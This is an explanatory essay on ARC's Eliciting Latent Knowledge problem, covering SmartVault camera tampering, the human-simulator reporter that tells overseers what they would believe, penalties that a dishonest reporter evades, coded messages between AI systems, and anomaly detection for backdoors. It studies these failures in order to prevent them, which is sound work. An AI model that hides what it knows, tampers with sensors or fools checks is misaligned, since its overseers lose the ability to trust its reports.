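Now suppose the SmartVault takes harmless-looking actions that make the camera replay a recording, and the thief takes the diamond unseen. Material is air and Source is a recording, but the video shows a perfect picture of the diamond. The direct translator again answers that the diamond is gone. The human simulator compares the 98 per cent chance of a safe diamond with the 0.01 per cent chance of a theft hidden by a flawless fake video, and gives a 99.99 per cent probability that the diamond is on the pedestal.

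| Scene | Used in training? | Material | Source | Video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | yes | diamond | room | diamond | on the pedestal | on the pedestal |
| Ordinary robbery | yes | air | room | empty pedestal | gone | gone |
| Clumsy tampering | yes | air | photograph | diamond, with the photograph's edge showing | gone | gone |
| Undetectable tampering | no | air | recording | diamond | gone | on the pedestal |

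The two reporters agree in the first three rows because both match the training labels. Let H(v, a) be the answer a person gives after seeing the videos v and the actions a. The training labels are H(v, a), and the human simulator outputs H(v, a) on every input, so it always matches them. The direct translator outputs the truth as far as the predictor knows it. The developer uses only scenes that people judge correctly, so the labels are true, and the direct translator matches them too, provided the predictor has understood the scene. Even a million more scenes of this kind would not distinguish the two reporters.

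Christiano and his co-authors claimed only that nothing in the naive strategy prevents training from finding the human simulator. If training does find it, the reporter approves all 1,000 top-rated sequences, and the owner is no better off than before.

They acknowledged that no real network will be a tidy Bayes net. But a predictor might reason this way about some things some of the time, and a method meant to work for every predictor must work for one that does. They also saw no reason that messier reasoning would make an honest reporter easier to train.

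"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives a second example, based on Conway's Game of Life, to show that its argument does not depend on loose talk about diamonds. In the game, cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain these counts by imagining objects. One kind of object, D, has a size of five and moves diagonally. To answer whether there is a D at some place, the direct translator looks for the exact pattern of cells that makes up a D, while the human simulator computes the counts and infers what a person would infer from them. If some other arrangement of cells gave the same counts, the human simulator would report a D that was not there.

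### What counts as a solution

Christiano and colleagues stated the problem for any model trained by gradient descent. They start from an ordinary model M, which a developer trains to get a low loss on some task without regard to safety. To solve ELK for M, one has to supply a modified model M⁺, which does everything M does and can then answer a question Q in English. One also has to supply a way of training M⁺ that uses about as much computation as training M. The solution succeeds if three things are true of the trained model:

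1. M⁺ takes about as long to run as M.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about as low as M's.
3. When someone asks Q, it does not give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer A′.

The limits on computation and loss express Christiano's standard of competitiveness. Without them, a developer could meet the third condition with a predictor too weak to know anything, because the condition allows for ignorance. If the thief fools the predictor too, M⁺ can answer that the diamond is safe and still meet the condition.

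The difficult word is "knows", for which they had no formal definition. They listed signs that together strongly suggest that a model which answered A knew that A′ was better. Suppose the question is whether the video shows what is really in the room, and the model answers "yes" when the camera is replaying a recording:

- The question is plainly about something in the world, and it was so in the training examples too.
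- The two answers are very different, as "yes" and "no" are here.
- The thing in question has observable effects that people roughly understand. For instance, a working camera shows anyone who walks past it.
- The model understands the words. It can predict how people talk about cameras and recordings, including in imaginary cases.
- The thing matters to the model's original task, because the predictor can't forecast the picture without keeping track of where it comes from.
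- Some feature of the model's computation reliably goes with the thing in question, and the model gets a lower loss because of this. In the small example, the feature is the Source node.
- On this particular input, that same feature makes the model's output much better in the real world than it would be if A were true. Suppose the recording has a flicker too faint for people to see. The predictor forecasts the flicker, which would be a mistake if the camera were showing the room.

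The last two signs resemble one of Christiano's 2019 ways of ascribing beliefs, based on how a computation's output depends on the facts. But a universal overseer had to compete with every reasonable ascription, while here a researcher can reject a training method after finding one clear case of a model hiding what it knows. Christiano and his co-authors did not know how to check for the signs in an arbitrary model, and they allowed that a model might show all of them without really knowing. They thought these problems could wait, because every method they had considered failed in cases where nobody would dispute that the model knew the right answer.

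### Why the questions are narrow

The report covers only "narrow" elicitation. The questions must already mean something to the person asking, and the answers must be clear to anyone who understands what is happening. The model does not have to teach people new concepts or settle borderline cases.

For example, someone sits in a chair at 7:05 in the evening and asks a minute later whether it is the same chair. The AI should answer "yes", even if it represents the world as constantly changing fields with no lasting objects. But if somebody has swapped the chair for one chosen to look identical, it would be plainly false to answer that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Christiano and colleagues cared less about what counts as the same chair than about why it looks the same. They wanted a reporter to distinguish the explanation a person would normally assume from any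 other that produces the same appearance.

The reporter can leave out a great deal when people have no explanation in mind. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and he picks 7 because of tiny machines in his brain. The reporter may say he chose at random, since Alice had no better explanation that could turn out to be false. But if she asks him for the capital of France, she assumes he says "Paris" because he remembers it. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would remember this and produces the answer, the reporter must not tell her that he learned it at school.

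They thought such modest answers might be enough to make powerful AI safe. If an AI keeps people alive and well and gives them time to think, their future selves can answer the harder questions about what they want. If it becomes unclear whether the people in the video are still human and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sketched how a person might use narrow answers to guide an AI. She asks about the versions of herself who might exist tomorrow under different plans, and picks the one whose judgement she would most trust, rather than asking how good each plan's long-term results are. If one of them has missed a meal, for example, she might prefer another. The AI then predicts which version of the following day the chosen self would pick, and so on through a long chain. Finally, it takes the action it predicts the last self in the chain would like best.

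A clever enemy could corrupt the chain without doing anything a person would notice. In the report's example, someone who wants the world full of paperclips shows a person a ten-second advertisement, and five years later she decides to devote her life to making paperclips. A narrow reporter would give no warning, because she doesn't understand how advertisements affect her values. Christiano and his co-authors suggested comparing her with the versions of herself who saw other advertisements. If almost all of them dislike the paperclip outcome, the AI should distrust the one who likes it. But this comparison could go wrong. If most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, most of her possible selves would be mad, and the AI would have to know to trust the familiar atmosphere. The case for stopping at narrow questions depends on this part of the report, which is much rougher than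 the rest.

### The builder and the breaker

The researchers wanted a method that works however capable the model becomes and whatever it learns. They feared that methods suited to AI of roughly human ability might fail soon after AI passed that level, with little warning and no time to replace them. They also expected the worst case to be easier to study in one way, because they could test ideas on simple imaginary examples instead of waiting for experiments.

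They describe their way of working as a game between a builder, who proposes training methods, and a breaker, who looks for ways they could fail. The naive strategy gives the first round:

1. The builder proposes to train the reporter on questions that people can answer confidently.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which the predictor and the people use different Bayes nets.
3. The builder says which reporter the method should find there, namely the direct translator.
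4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the method might find instead, namely the human simulator.
5. The builder may object that the breaker's story is implausible, and may ask for more details in order to find a contradiction in it.

If the builder's objection succeeds, the breaker has to find another story, and if it fails, the builder has to find another method. Either can demand more precision at any time, which Christiano and colleagues thought gave the game a role like that of proof in mathematics. But the breaker can't win with just any bad model. For example, a reporter that answers truthfully until 2022 and then says "banana" would also fit the training data, but Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside because ordinary penalties on needlessly complicated models would deal with them.

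A single convincing story of how a method could fail is enough to reject it, even if the story is unlikely. This rule is strict, since it would reject a method that worked on nine predictors out of ten, which would be well worth having. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" accepts that practical work would need other standards, and an appendix recommends training many different reporters and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. It keeps the strict rule for theoretical work because the alternatives rely on luck. Optimists the researchers had spoken to expected either that honest answers would come easily even from very capable AI, or that people could manage with weaker systems until those systems had helped to solve the problem. The researchers had met nobody who expected models to withhold basic facts from people and was unconcerned about it.

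Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. He and his co-authors thought the game might end without a solution, if they found a test case that defeated every method they could think of and made them doubt that ELK is possible.

### Ontology identification, from 2011 to 2020

*ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement that the Alignment Research Center published on 14 December 2021, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Researchers had worked on this problem for a decade under the name "ontology identification". An ontology is the set of things and categories that a model of the world contains. Christiano's 2019 bridging hypotheses were an earlier attempt at the problem.

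The earliest known account, according to the ELK report, is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc considered an agent whose goal is stated in terms of its model of the world. Suppose it has learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. The old goal no longer refers to anything in the new model, and the agent cannot make plans until it has translated the goal. One could avoid the crisis by giving the agent a goal about its own sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc rejected this because people who build agents care about the world, and an agent might manipulate a signal that only represents it.

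His solution is a mapping φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over the states of the old one. If U is the old goal, the value of a new state s is

U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o),

where the sum is over the old states o. He looked for φ together with a second mapping that runs the other way, and wanted each model to be able to stand in for the other. If one translates a new state into the old model, takes an action there and translates the result back, the outcome should be close to what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc measured each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and searched for the pair of mappings with the smallest total.

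De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It assigns a value of 1 to being at the right end and 0 to being anywhere else. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best mapping from ten runs of the search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It matched the new second place to the old second place and the new fourth to the old third, and divided the new middle place about equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other place got 0, as one would hope. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models.

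Christiano and colleagues pointed out that it also fails when someone has tampered with the sensors. In the corridor example, suppose the new model also contains a side room with a picture of the corridor's right end painted on its wall. An agent in this room sees what it would see at the right end. If it steps right it stays where it is, and if it steps left it returns to the corridor. The mapping that best reproduces the old model's predictions sends the side room to the right end, so the agent values being in the side room as much as being at the real right end. The human simulator likewise treats a fake as the thing it looks like.

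MIRI's 2016 agenda raised the same difficulty with the example of a system that could fake a sandwich for its sensors. Taylor and colleagues noted that existing designs for agents with goals in the outside world required a programmer to specify what form a state of the world takes. The programmer doesn't know that form when a network has learned its own model. Christiano and his co-authors liked the intuition behind the agenda's proposal to compare states by slowly changing features, but could not turn it into a promising approach to ELK.

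Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had described something very close to the human simulator in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's camera, and a second person presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The developer wants the AI to learn the concept of a strawberry. But each label is the last step in a chain of causes that runs from the strawberry through the second person's eyes and judgement to her finger on the button. If she slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry, no fact about strawberries explains the label. An AI that understands her well enough can always predict the button better by modelling her than by modelling strawberries. It also can't find out what she meant by experiment, because if it puts a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal, she presses the button.

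Yudkowsky considered stopping the AI from using its model of the second person. He worried that it would then define a strawberry by properties so complicated that they amounted to a hidden description of what fools her. He still thought the problem might be solvable, for example by capping the concept's complexity once the AI had learned it well enough.

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked what it would mean to translate between two models. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, all of which they infer from what they see and hear. Such inferred quantities are called latent variables. An AI that learns from people's ratings of pictures may find that they give very low ratings to worlds with mass graves in the news, and conclude that they prefer killings that nobody reports. It is not obvious how to tell the AI to satisfy their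 real preferences instead, because latent variables belong to a person's model and may match nothing outside it, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy. Wentworth's problem is to say which things in the world, if any, a model's latent variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means.

Christiano and colleagues regarded this as essentially the same problem as ontology identification. They had no general account of the correspondence either. They supposed that the predictor's model and the person's model both correspond in some way to reality, and that the direct translator translates from one to the other by way of reality. But they could start without a theory of what makes a translation right, because they only needed examples where the right translation was obvious. Their restriction to narrow questions excludes cases like ghosts.

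They wrote that readers who found ELK important should give significant credit to researchers at MIRI, who had been interested in the problem long before them. They claimed three main differences:

- They wanted good answers only in cases as clear as a hacked camera. Earlier work often dwelt on edge cases, and aimed at a translation robust enough to judge actions that push the world into unfamiliar states.
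- They considered a model trained by gradient descent, where de Blanc considered an agent that revises its model as it learns. They thought this was mostly a difference of framing.
- They were less willing to assume that a network contains anything one would ordinarily call a model of the world.

The third point is the most substantial. In de Blanc's example the change of ontology is clean, because something more fundamental replaces atoms. Christiano and his co-authors were much more worried about networks that reason in ways that people have no concepts for. They considered calling the report "narrow ontology identification", but chose a new name after talking to other researchers, including some at MIRI. They used the older term for the special case where the model does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one.

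"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" differs from Yudkowsky mainly on where to start. He was chiefly concerned with mistakes in the labels, but most of the report assumes perfect labels, because training might find the human simulator even then. According to the report, a method that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect would probably tolerate at least a few mistakes.

### How Christiano reached the problem

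Christiano had begun with the more alarming possibility that gradient descent might produce a competent consequentialist, a model that has its own goals and chooses its outputs for their consequences. Such a model could do well in training only because that served its goals. He therefore looked for ways to learn what such an agent knows without training the agent itself, so that people could use its knowledge directly and developers would not need the agent. His main candidate was imitative generalization.

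But the search might find a model of the world that describes the vault entirely in terms of atoms, along with a simple rule for reading the camera's picture off the atoms. An agent that cares only about the picture can plan with this model directly. People given the same model can also predict the picture, but they can't find the diamond in it, so they can't tell whether the agent's plan is dangerous. This problem, called ontology identification, was the most obvious core difficulty that remained.

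The report leaves the problem of a consequentialist inside the predictor for later. If a predictor trains a smaller model inside itself, or uses one to choose its own steps of reasoning, that inner model may also have latent knowledge, which the reporter would have to elicit too. Christiano and colleagues hoped to apply a solution for the simple case to the inner model as well. They did not know whether ontology identification was 50 per cent or 5 per cent of what remained of ELK.

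### What changed from the statements of 2020 and 2021

The two reporters are the IntendedAnswer and HumanAnswer of the June post under new names. The human simulator also takes over the role of BAD, the dishonest model in "Inaccessible Information". BAD picks the answer it predicts the trainer will score highest, whereas the human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the videos and the actions. BAD and the human simulator usually give the same answer, but they differ when the score depends on something other than what the person would believe.

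Suppose the trainer, before she scores the answers, sends a guard into the vault who will find the pedestal empty. BAD predicts the visit and reports the theft, while the human simulator uses only the video and answers that the diamond is safe. Or suppose the video is blurred, so that a person would be 60 per cent sure the diamond is there, and the trainer gives low scores to hesitant answers. The human simulator reports 60 per cent, and BAD answers "yes". BAD needs a model of how its trainer assigns scores, while the human simulator needs only a model of how people draw conclusions. The human simulator is therefore easier to analyse, but a method that rules it out may still allow BAD.

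In the report, Christiano kept his basic argument that an honest model and a dishonest one can match on everything people can check. He also kept his demand for competitiveness, now stated as explicit limits on running time, training cost and loss. He now defined the problem only by whether a model gives an answer that it knows to be worse than another, rather than by which facts training happens to make accessible. The new definition also leaves out the competition for influence that made inaccessible information dangerous, though that competition is still the reason for wanting a solution.

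Like the June post, the report allows the dishonest model to have its own model of human reasoning. A developer therefore can't solve the problem just by stopping the reporter from reusing what the predictor has learned about people, and the problem also arises when the predictor has learned nothing about people.

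## Why better data and penalties did not solve it

The naive strategy does not favour the direct translator over the human simulator, because both answer correctly in every scene that people can label. A builder can try to fix this with better data, by finding scenes where the human simulator is wrong but the developer still knows the truth. He can also add a regularizer, a penalty that makes training favour one reporter even when both answer equally well. Christiano and colleagues considered three ways of getting better data and five penalties, and found a counterexample to each.

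### A human operator who labels his own tricks

In the naive strategy, people label the scene after watching the video. A trusted person could instead operate the SmartVault, try to fool the observers, and then label the scene himself. He would know what he did, so his labels would be correct even when the observers were wrong.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9 to tamper with the camera. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the same wrong answer and loses points. The direct translator reports the tampering, as long as the predictor's model of the scene includes it.

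The breaker replies with a more thorough human simulator. People can understand the operator's trick, so a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts could check all 100 flaws and find it. It would miss a trick only if the predictor had missed it too, and then the direct translator would also be wrong. Training on the labelled scenes therefore no longer favours the direct translator over the human simulator.

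The two reporters still differ once a very capable AI runs the vault. It might corrupt the camera's memory with actions that look harmless, by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. The thorough human simulator has no concept of this attack, so it reports that the diamond is safe. Human operators can't supply training examples of the attack either, because anyone who carried it out by accident would not realize it and would label the scene wrongly.

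### Science with AI assistants

If the attacks depend on things people don't understand, the builder can try to extend what people understand. Amplification and debate could help by producing AI assistants that run experiments, weigh arguments and explain the results. Christiano had spent years on the obstacles to such methods, including the obfuscated arguments of 2020. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" set these obstacles aside and assumed that the assistants do science as well as their training allows and honestly describe what they find.

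An operator who has learned about transistors from his assistants can carry out the new attack and label it correctly. A reporter that relies only on the concepts people had before they learned this gets the scene wrong.

The breaker replies that there is no particular reason to expect the assistants to learn as efficiently as the predictor. The predictor got its knowledge from gradient descent, while the assistants have to reach the same knowledge through steps that people can follow. The report's example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train.

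Suppose, using invented numbers, that the predictor costs $100 million to train. Hiring assistants who can explain 90 per cent of what it knows costs another $10 million, and hiring assistants who can explain the rest costs $10 billion. A developer who has to stay competitive stops at 90 per cent. A reporter that simulates people with that much knowledge then fits every label but misses any attack that depends on the other 10 per cent.

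This argument extended the problem beyond amplification. If it is right, making assistants more honest or debates more reliable won't be enough, because a gap would remain even if they worked perfectly. But the argument only describes a possibility. Christiano and his co-authors accepted that the builder could answer it by showing that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can learn, with similar resources, though they did not see how he could show this.

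### Letting people adopt the best model

The third source of data is imitative generalization, which uses gradient descent to search for the change to people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions. Using gradient descent might remove the difference in the resources needed. The researchers again assumed the best case, in which the search finds the best model possible with the available resources and people can use it to make predictions.

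The breaker responds by raising the problem of ontology identification. If people can't find the diamond in the best model, they can use that model to label only the video. The word "diamond" might also refer to something else in the model, which is worse if nobody notices.

Christiano and colleagues thought the problem might still be solvable. They imagined aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the simulation's code, along with the program that turns it into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules in that code themselves. With the code, they might need only a few years to work out which parts of it represent tables and people, and the right answer might be obvious once they saw it.

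That is a hope, though, and the researchers wanted to explain how people would recognise the right match for any model they might receive. People with a model that predicts well still have to choose among possible translations of it, which is the choice between reporters that the researchers started with.

By early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspected that better data alone could not solve the problem. Its contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, advised entrants that they would probably have to "open up the black box" and penalise something about a model's structure as well as its behaviour. The 2026 theorem by Friedl and colleagues supports this by showing that feedback about behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty.

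### Penalties on size and time

With a penalty, the developer trains the reporter to minimise

(loss on the answers) + λ · R,

where R measures some feature of the reporter and λ sets how much it counts. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, the one with the smaller R wins.

One candidate for R is complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor. If the developer trains a separate reporter for each question, each direct translator needs to cover only a few concepts.

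However, the model of human thought has a fixed size, while the translation can grow without any obvious limit. Suppose the human model takes a million bits to describe. If the predictor thinks in terms of solid objects, a rule for counting the people in a room might take 10,000 bits. If it thinks in terms of molecules, atoms or fields, the rule gets longer at each step and may pass a million bits. Similarly, in the Game of Life example, the direct translator has to store a pattern with twice as many cells to find an object twice as large, while a person's description of how the object behaves gets only slightly longer. Christiano and colleagues admitted that the physics example was unrealistic, but thought existing networks were already intricate enough that translating them might be complex.

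The developer could penalise computation time instead. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to work out everything a person would infer from the video, while the direct translator looks up the answer in the predictor. That lookup is also slow if the predictor has 10 trillion nodes and the answer depends on a large share of them. But the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already inferred about what happened, so answering honestly might be faster if the training scenes contained hard enough puzzles.

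The counterexample is that the puzzles may not be hard enough, or may be hard for everyone. For instance, neither a person nor the predictor can work out the contents of an encrypted message from the coded text, so such a scene gives the direct translator no advantage. The researchers considered this one of their weakest counterexamples, and could not rule out a clever set of scenes that would take the human simulator a long time but be easy for a reporter that knew what had happened.

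### The robber who tampers first

The predictor works out what will happen in the vault before it works out what the camera will show. The human simulator needs the finished video, while the direct translator needs only the earlier results about the diamond. The developer can therefore penalise a reporter for all the computation behind the numbers it reads, plus its own. (Without the second part, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo all the work itself.)

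In a case that favours this penalty, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips long after he has gone. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips before the video ends, because that affects what a person will believe.

But sometimes the predictor can compute what a person will believe before it can compute what is true, and this defeats the penalty. Suppose the predictor works through a ten-minute scene in order and uses one unit of computation for each minute of the scene. The question is whether the diamond will be in the room at the end. The times and the first scene are invented.

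1. In a training scene, a harmless fault freezes the picture at minute 3. No observer notices, and nobody touches the diamond. The direct translator has to follow all ten minutes before it can answer "yes".
2. A different reporter answers "yes" as soon as it can show *either* that the diamond will be in the room *or* that a person will believe it is. It stops at minute 3.
3. This shortcut never costs the reporter a point in training, because the developer uses only scenes where people's beliefs are correct. It has a lower penalty than the direct translator, so training favours it.
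4. In use, a skilled robber tampers with the camera at minute 2 so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens. He will take the diamond only if he can do so undetected, and the predictor can't tell whether he will until minute 6. He takes it.

| Scene | Direct translator | Reporter with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Training: frozen picture, no theft | "yes" at minute 10 (true) | "yes" at minute 3 (true) |
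| Use: tampering, then theft | "no" at minute 6 (true) | "yes" at minute 2 (false) |

At minute 2 the theft is still uncertain, but no person will ever see any sign of it, so a reporter using the shortcut can stop there. Looking for such shortcuts also takes computation, but when the predictor is enormous, each further step takes so much that even a small chance of stopping early makes the search worthwhile. Christiano and colleagues noted that the reporter can stop even earlier, once it finds that a person is unlikely to be very confident the diamond is gone.

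### Penalties that look beyond a single answer

The direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find the diamond, it might check whether that predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would produce nonsense in a predictor that used those nodes for something else. The human simulator reads only the videos and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. This suggests penalising a reporter more heavily the more predictors it would work with.

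A dishonest reporter can avoid the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like. Before answering each question, it quickly checks whether it is connected to that predictor. If it is, it answers as a human simulator; otherwise, it gives nonsense answers. The reporter then works with only one predictor, but it has to store a description of that predictor.

Whether this works depends on the length of the predictor's description. Suppose the direct translator takes 5,000 units to describe and the human simulator 1,000. If the predictor takes 10,000, the memorising version totals 11,000 and the penalty favours the direct translator. If the predictor takes only 300, the total is 1,300 and the penalty favours the memorising version. A predictor can be huge and still have a short description, as a simulation of trillions of atoms does if they all obey the same few laws. But a good predictor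 also has to include the starting state of the atoms, including those that make up people, and this may take a very long description. The researchers doubted that this would make the penalty work, but said the question was not completely settled.

The remaining penalty is for inconsistency between answers about different scenes. In the report's example, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Across ordinary plans, the vault stops him 1 per cent of the time and tampers with the camera 1 per cent of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about 2 per cent of scenes. Some plans include an innocent-looking step, X, such as repeatedly reading the same place in memory. X helps to corrupt the camera, which raises the chance of tampering to 49 per cent. People can notice X, but don't know that it matters.

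When a plan includes X, the diamond looks safe about half the time. In each of these cases, the human simulator answers as a person would, treating tampering and a successful defence as equally likely. Over all plans with X, it gives a 25 per cent chance of tampering, a 25 per cent chance of a successful defence, and almost no chance of both. If the two events were independent, both would happen about 6 per cent of the time. The direct translator gives a 49 per cent chance of tampering, a 1 per cent chance of a successful defence, and about a half per cent chance of both, which is what independence implies. So a person who compares many answers can spot a suspicious pattern without understanding the attack.

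To pass such checks, a dishonest reporter would have to give consistent answers across a vast number of scenes without knowing which ones the developer will compare. Christiano and colleagues compared this to a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions two provers separately. Because neither prover knows what the other has been asked, the two can convince the verifier of far more than one could, and honesty is their best strategy on many more problems.

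The breaker replies that a reporter can learn to look consistent. It can start with the human simulator's answers, find the patterns that would expose it, and adjust its answers to cancel them. To do this, it needs information about where human expectations are wrong. A smaller model might reveal those errors, so the reporter may not need to run the predictor many times. If the human model has N nodes, the smaller model has 2N, and the predictor has a trillion times N, the reporter can run the smaller model thousands of times and still use less computation than a direct translator.

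The researchers called this argument very far from watertight. They thought it quite possible that some consistency check would make honesty require much less computation. They had first thought the main difficulty was finding any penalty that favoured the direct translator, but several of their ideas could handle the simplest cases. They were no longer sure a fundamental difficulty existed, and thought that if one did, nobody had yet found a counterexample that isolated it.

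### Examining the reasons for consistency

The researchers were most excited about asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will usually still be there at minute 11, and both reporters give answers that fit. The direct translator's answers fit because the predictor itself connects the two facts. In a very simple predictor, each fact might have its own neuron, with a large weight between them. The human simulator's answers fit because it looks for a story in which diamonds stay where they are.

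If a developer could trace the reasons for a reporter's consistency, she could tell an honest reporter from a dishonest one even when their answers were identical. A scheme for looking consistent would not help a dishonest reporter much, because she would trace its consistency to that scheme. Christiano and colleagues suggested that training could favour the simplest reasons, or reasons that lie in the predictor rather than the reporter.

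They also suggested treating honesty as a hypothesis to test. Let H be the claim that the predictor and the person are thinking about the same reality, and that the reporter matches up their concepts correctly. The developer compares how likely she would be to find a given reason if H were true with how likely she would be to find it for a random reporter. If H starts with odds of one to a million, and a reason is 10 million times more likely under H, the odds become ten to one in favour. The human simulator would fail this test because its search would produce a consistent story for almost any predictor, so its consistency is hardly evidence for H.

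The researchers admitted that this was vague. They could not say exactly what a reason is, or how a training method would use one.

### Two objections

Some readers thought it unreasonable to reject a method because of one imagined failure, and preferred to rank methods by how much each reduces the risk. ARC defended its test partly on practical grounds, since work on paper is quicker than experiments and can deal with failures that existing models are too weak to show. Even a method that fails the test may be useful, and developers who know how it fails can watch for that failure.

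If someone handed Christiano and colleagues a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many different reporters, label some of the data with extreme care, and keep some of it from the predictor so that it could not determine for certain what the evaluators knew. They thought this might well work in straightforward cases but would almost certainly fail for large models that carry out their own optimization.

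This is a good defence of the worst-case standard as a way of doing research, but it does not show that real networks resemble the counterexamples. Most of the counterexamples need a predictor so large or so strange that simulating a person is easier than translating it. Still, experiments have not so far supported the optimists who expected something like the naive strategy to work. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for steering models on tasks that people can't supervise, including methods that generalize from easy questions to hard ones. No method performed reliably on all three of the paper's challenges.

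Another objection is that researchers could skip the reporter and use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, to read the predictor's knowledge directly. Christiano and his co-authors agreed that this would work in easy cases. If one neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room, a researcher can find it by hand, though she has to check that it doesn't represent whether a *person thinks* the diamond is there.

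Interpretability is hard when "diamond" corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internal numbers. A researcher who searches through enough complicated functions will find some that look right, including ones that reconstruct what a human would believe from the predicted video. To choose between them, she needs consistency checks and a preference for some interpretations over others. If she could define these fully, a developer could use them to train an honest reporter. Without a full definition, she has no assurance that her interpretations will be right for a more capable model. Researchers who use interpretability therefore still face the choice between the two reporters, although they may find that it is easier in real networks than in the worst case.

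### The prize and the forecasts

In its report, ARC predicted significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano had put the chance of major progress in that time at 25 per cent.

To bring in new ideas, ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for methods that survived every counterexample ARC had found. A method had to work in a world with nine awkward features. For example, the predictor could be far larger than the human model but simpler to describe, and some tampering would leave no trace that any later action could reveal. Entrants could win without solving the whole problem, as long as they forced ARC to think of a new counterexample.

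The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. ARC had already considered most of the approaches, and it found counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, which covered about 90 per cent of the entries.

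Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly between similar scenes, a fix that Christiano had considered in June 2021. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so the direct translator's answers would be the ones that change abruptly, and it would be penalised.

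Many entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. But the reporter could use its answers to send coded messages. If people don't know what is happening on the far side of the Moon, the reporter can say anything about it, and the other AI can learn to interpret those answers as information about something else.

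Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, among others, suggested training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. An honest reporter for a weak predictor might be simple, and each step might require only a small change to keep it honest. Many machine learning researchers have a similar hope. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might at some point start modelling the world in a completely new way, for example by tracking whole objects as well as cells in the Game of Life. The reporter would then have to learn a whole new translation at once to stay honest, and adding a human simulator for the new part might be simpler.

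By the end of 2022 ARC had no worst-case solution and no proof that one was impossible. It had a new research programme, and whether Christiano's 25 per cent forecast came true depends on how much progress that represents. He had given a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and the question is still open in 2026.

### From translation to explanation

The new programme developed from the idea about reasons. In late 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a way to detect tampering without translating the predictor's knowledge into human terms.

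1. The developer collects scenes in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. She finds an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera in these scenes. It might be that light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same.
3. In a new scene where the predictor also forecasts a diamond on camera, she tests whether this explanation still holds.

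If a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because he built the fake to match, not because the diamond's atoms stayed where they were. That explanation would fail even if he could copy the diamond atom by atom. The developer only has to know that the usual explanation no longer applies, not what the robber did or where the predictor represents diamonds.

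The method requires a precise definition of an explanation, a way to test whether one applies, and a way to find explanations for large networks. ARC thought the last would be quite difficult, with a good chance of proving impossible. It suggested practising on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. Researchers know which inputs contain the trigger, so they can easily check whether a method has detected the abnormal mechanism.

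In October 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* said that ARC had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the 2021 report. ARC still considered anomaly detection the most promising way to distinguish the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, and ELK was one of the intended uses. A 2025 post on ARC's blog described that year's theoretical progress as the fastest its author had seen there since 2022.

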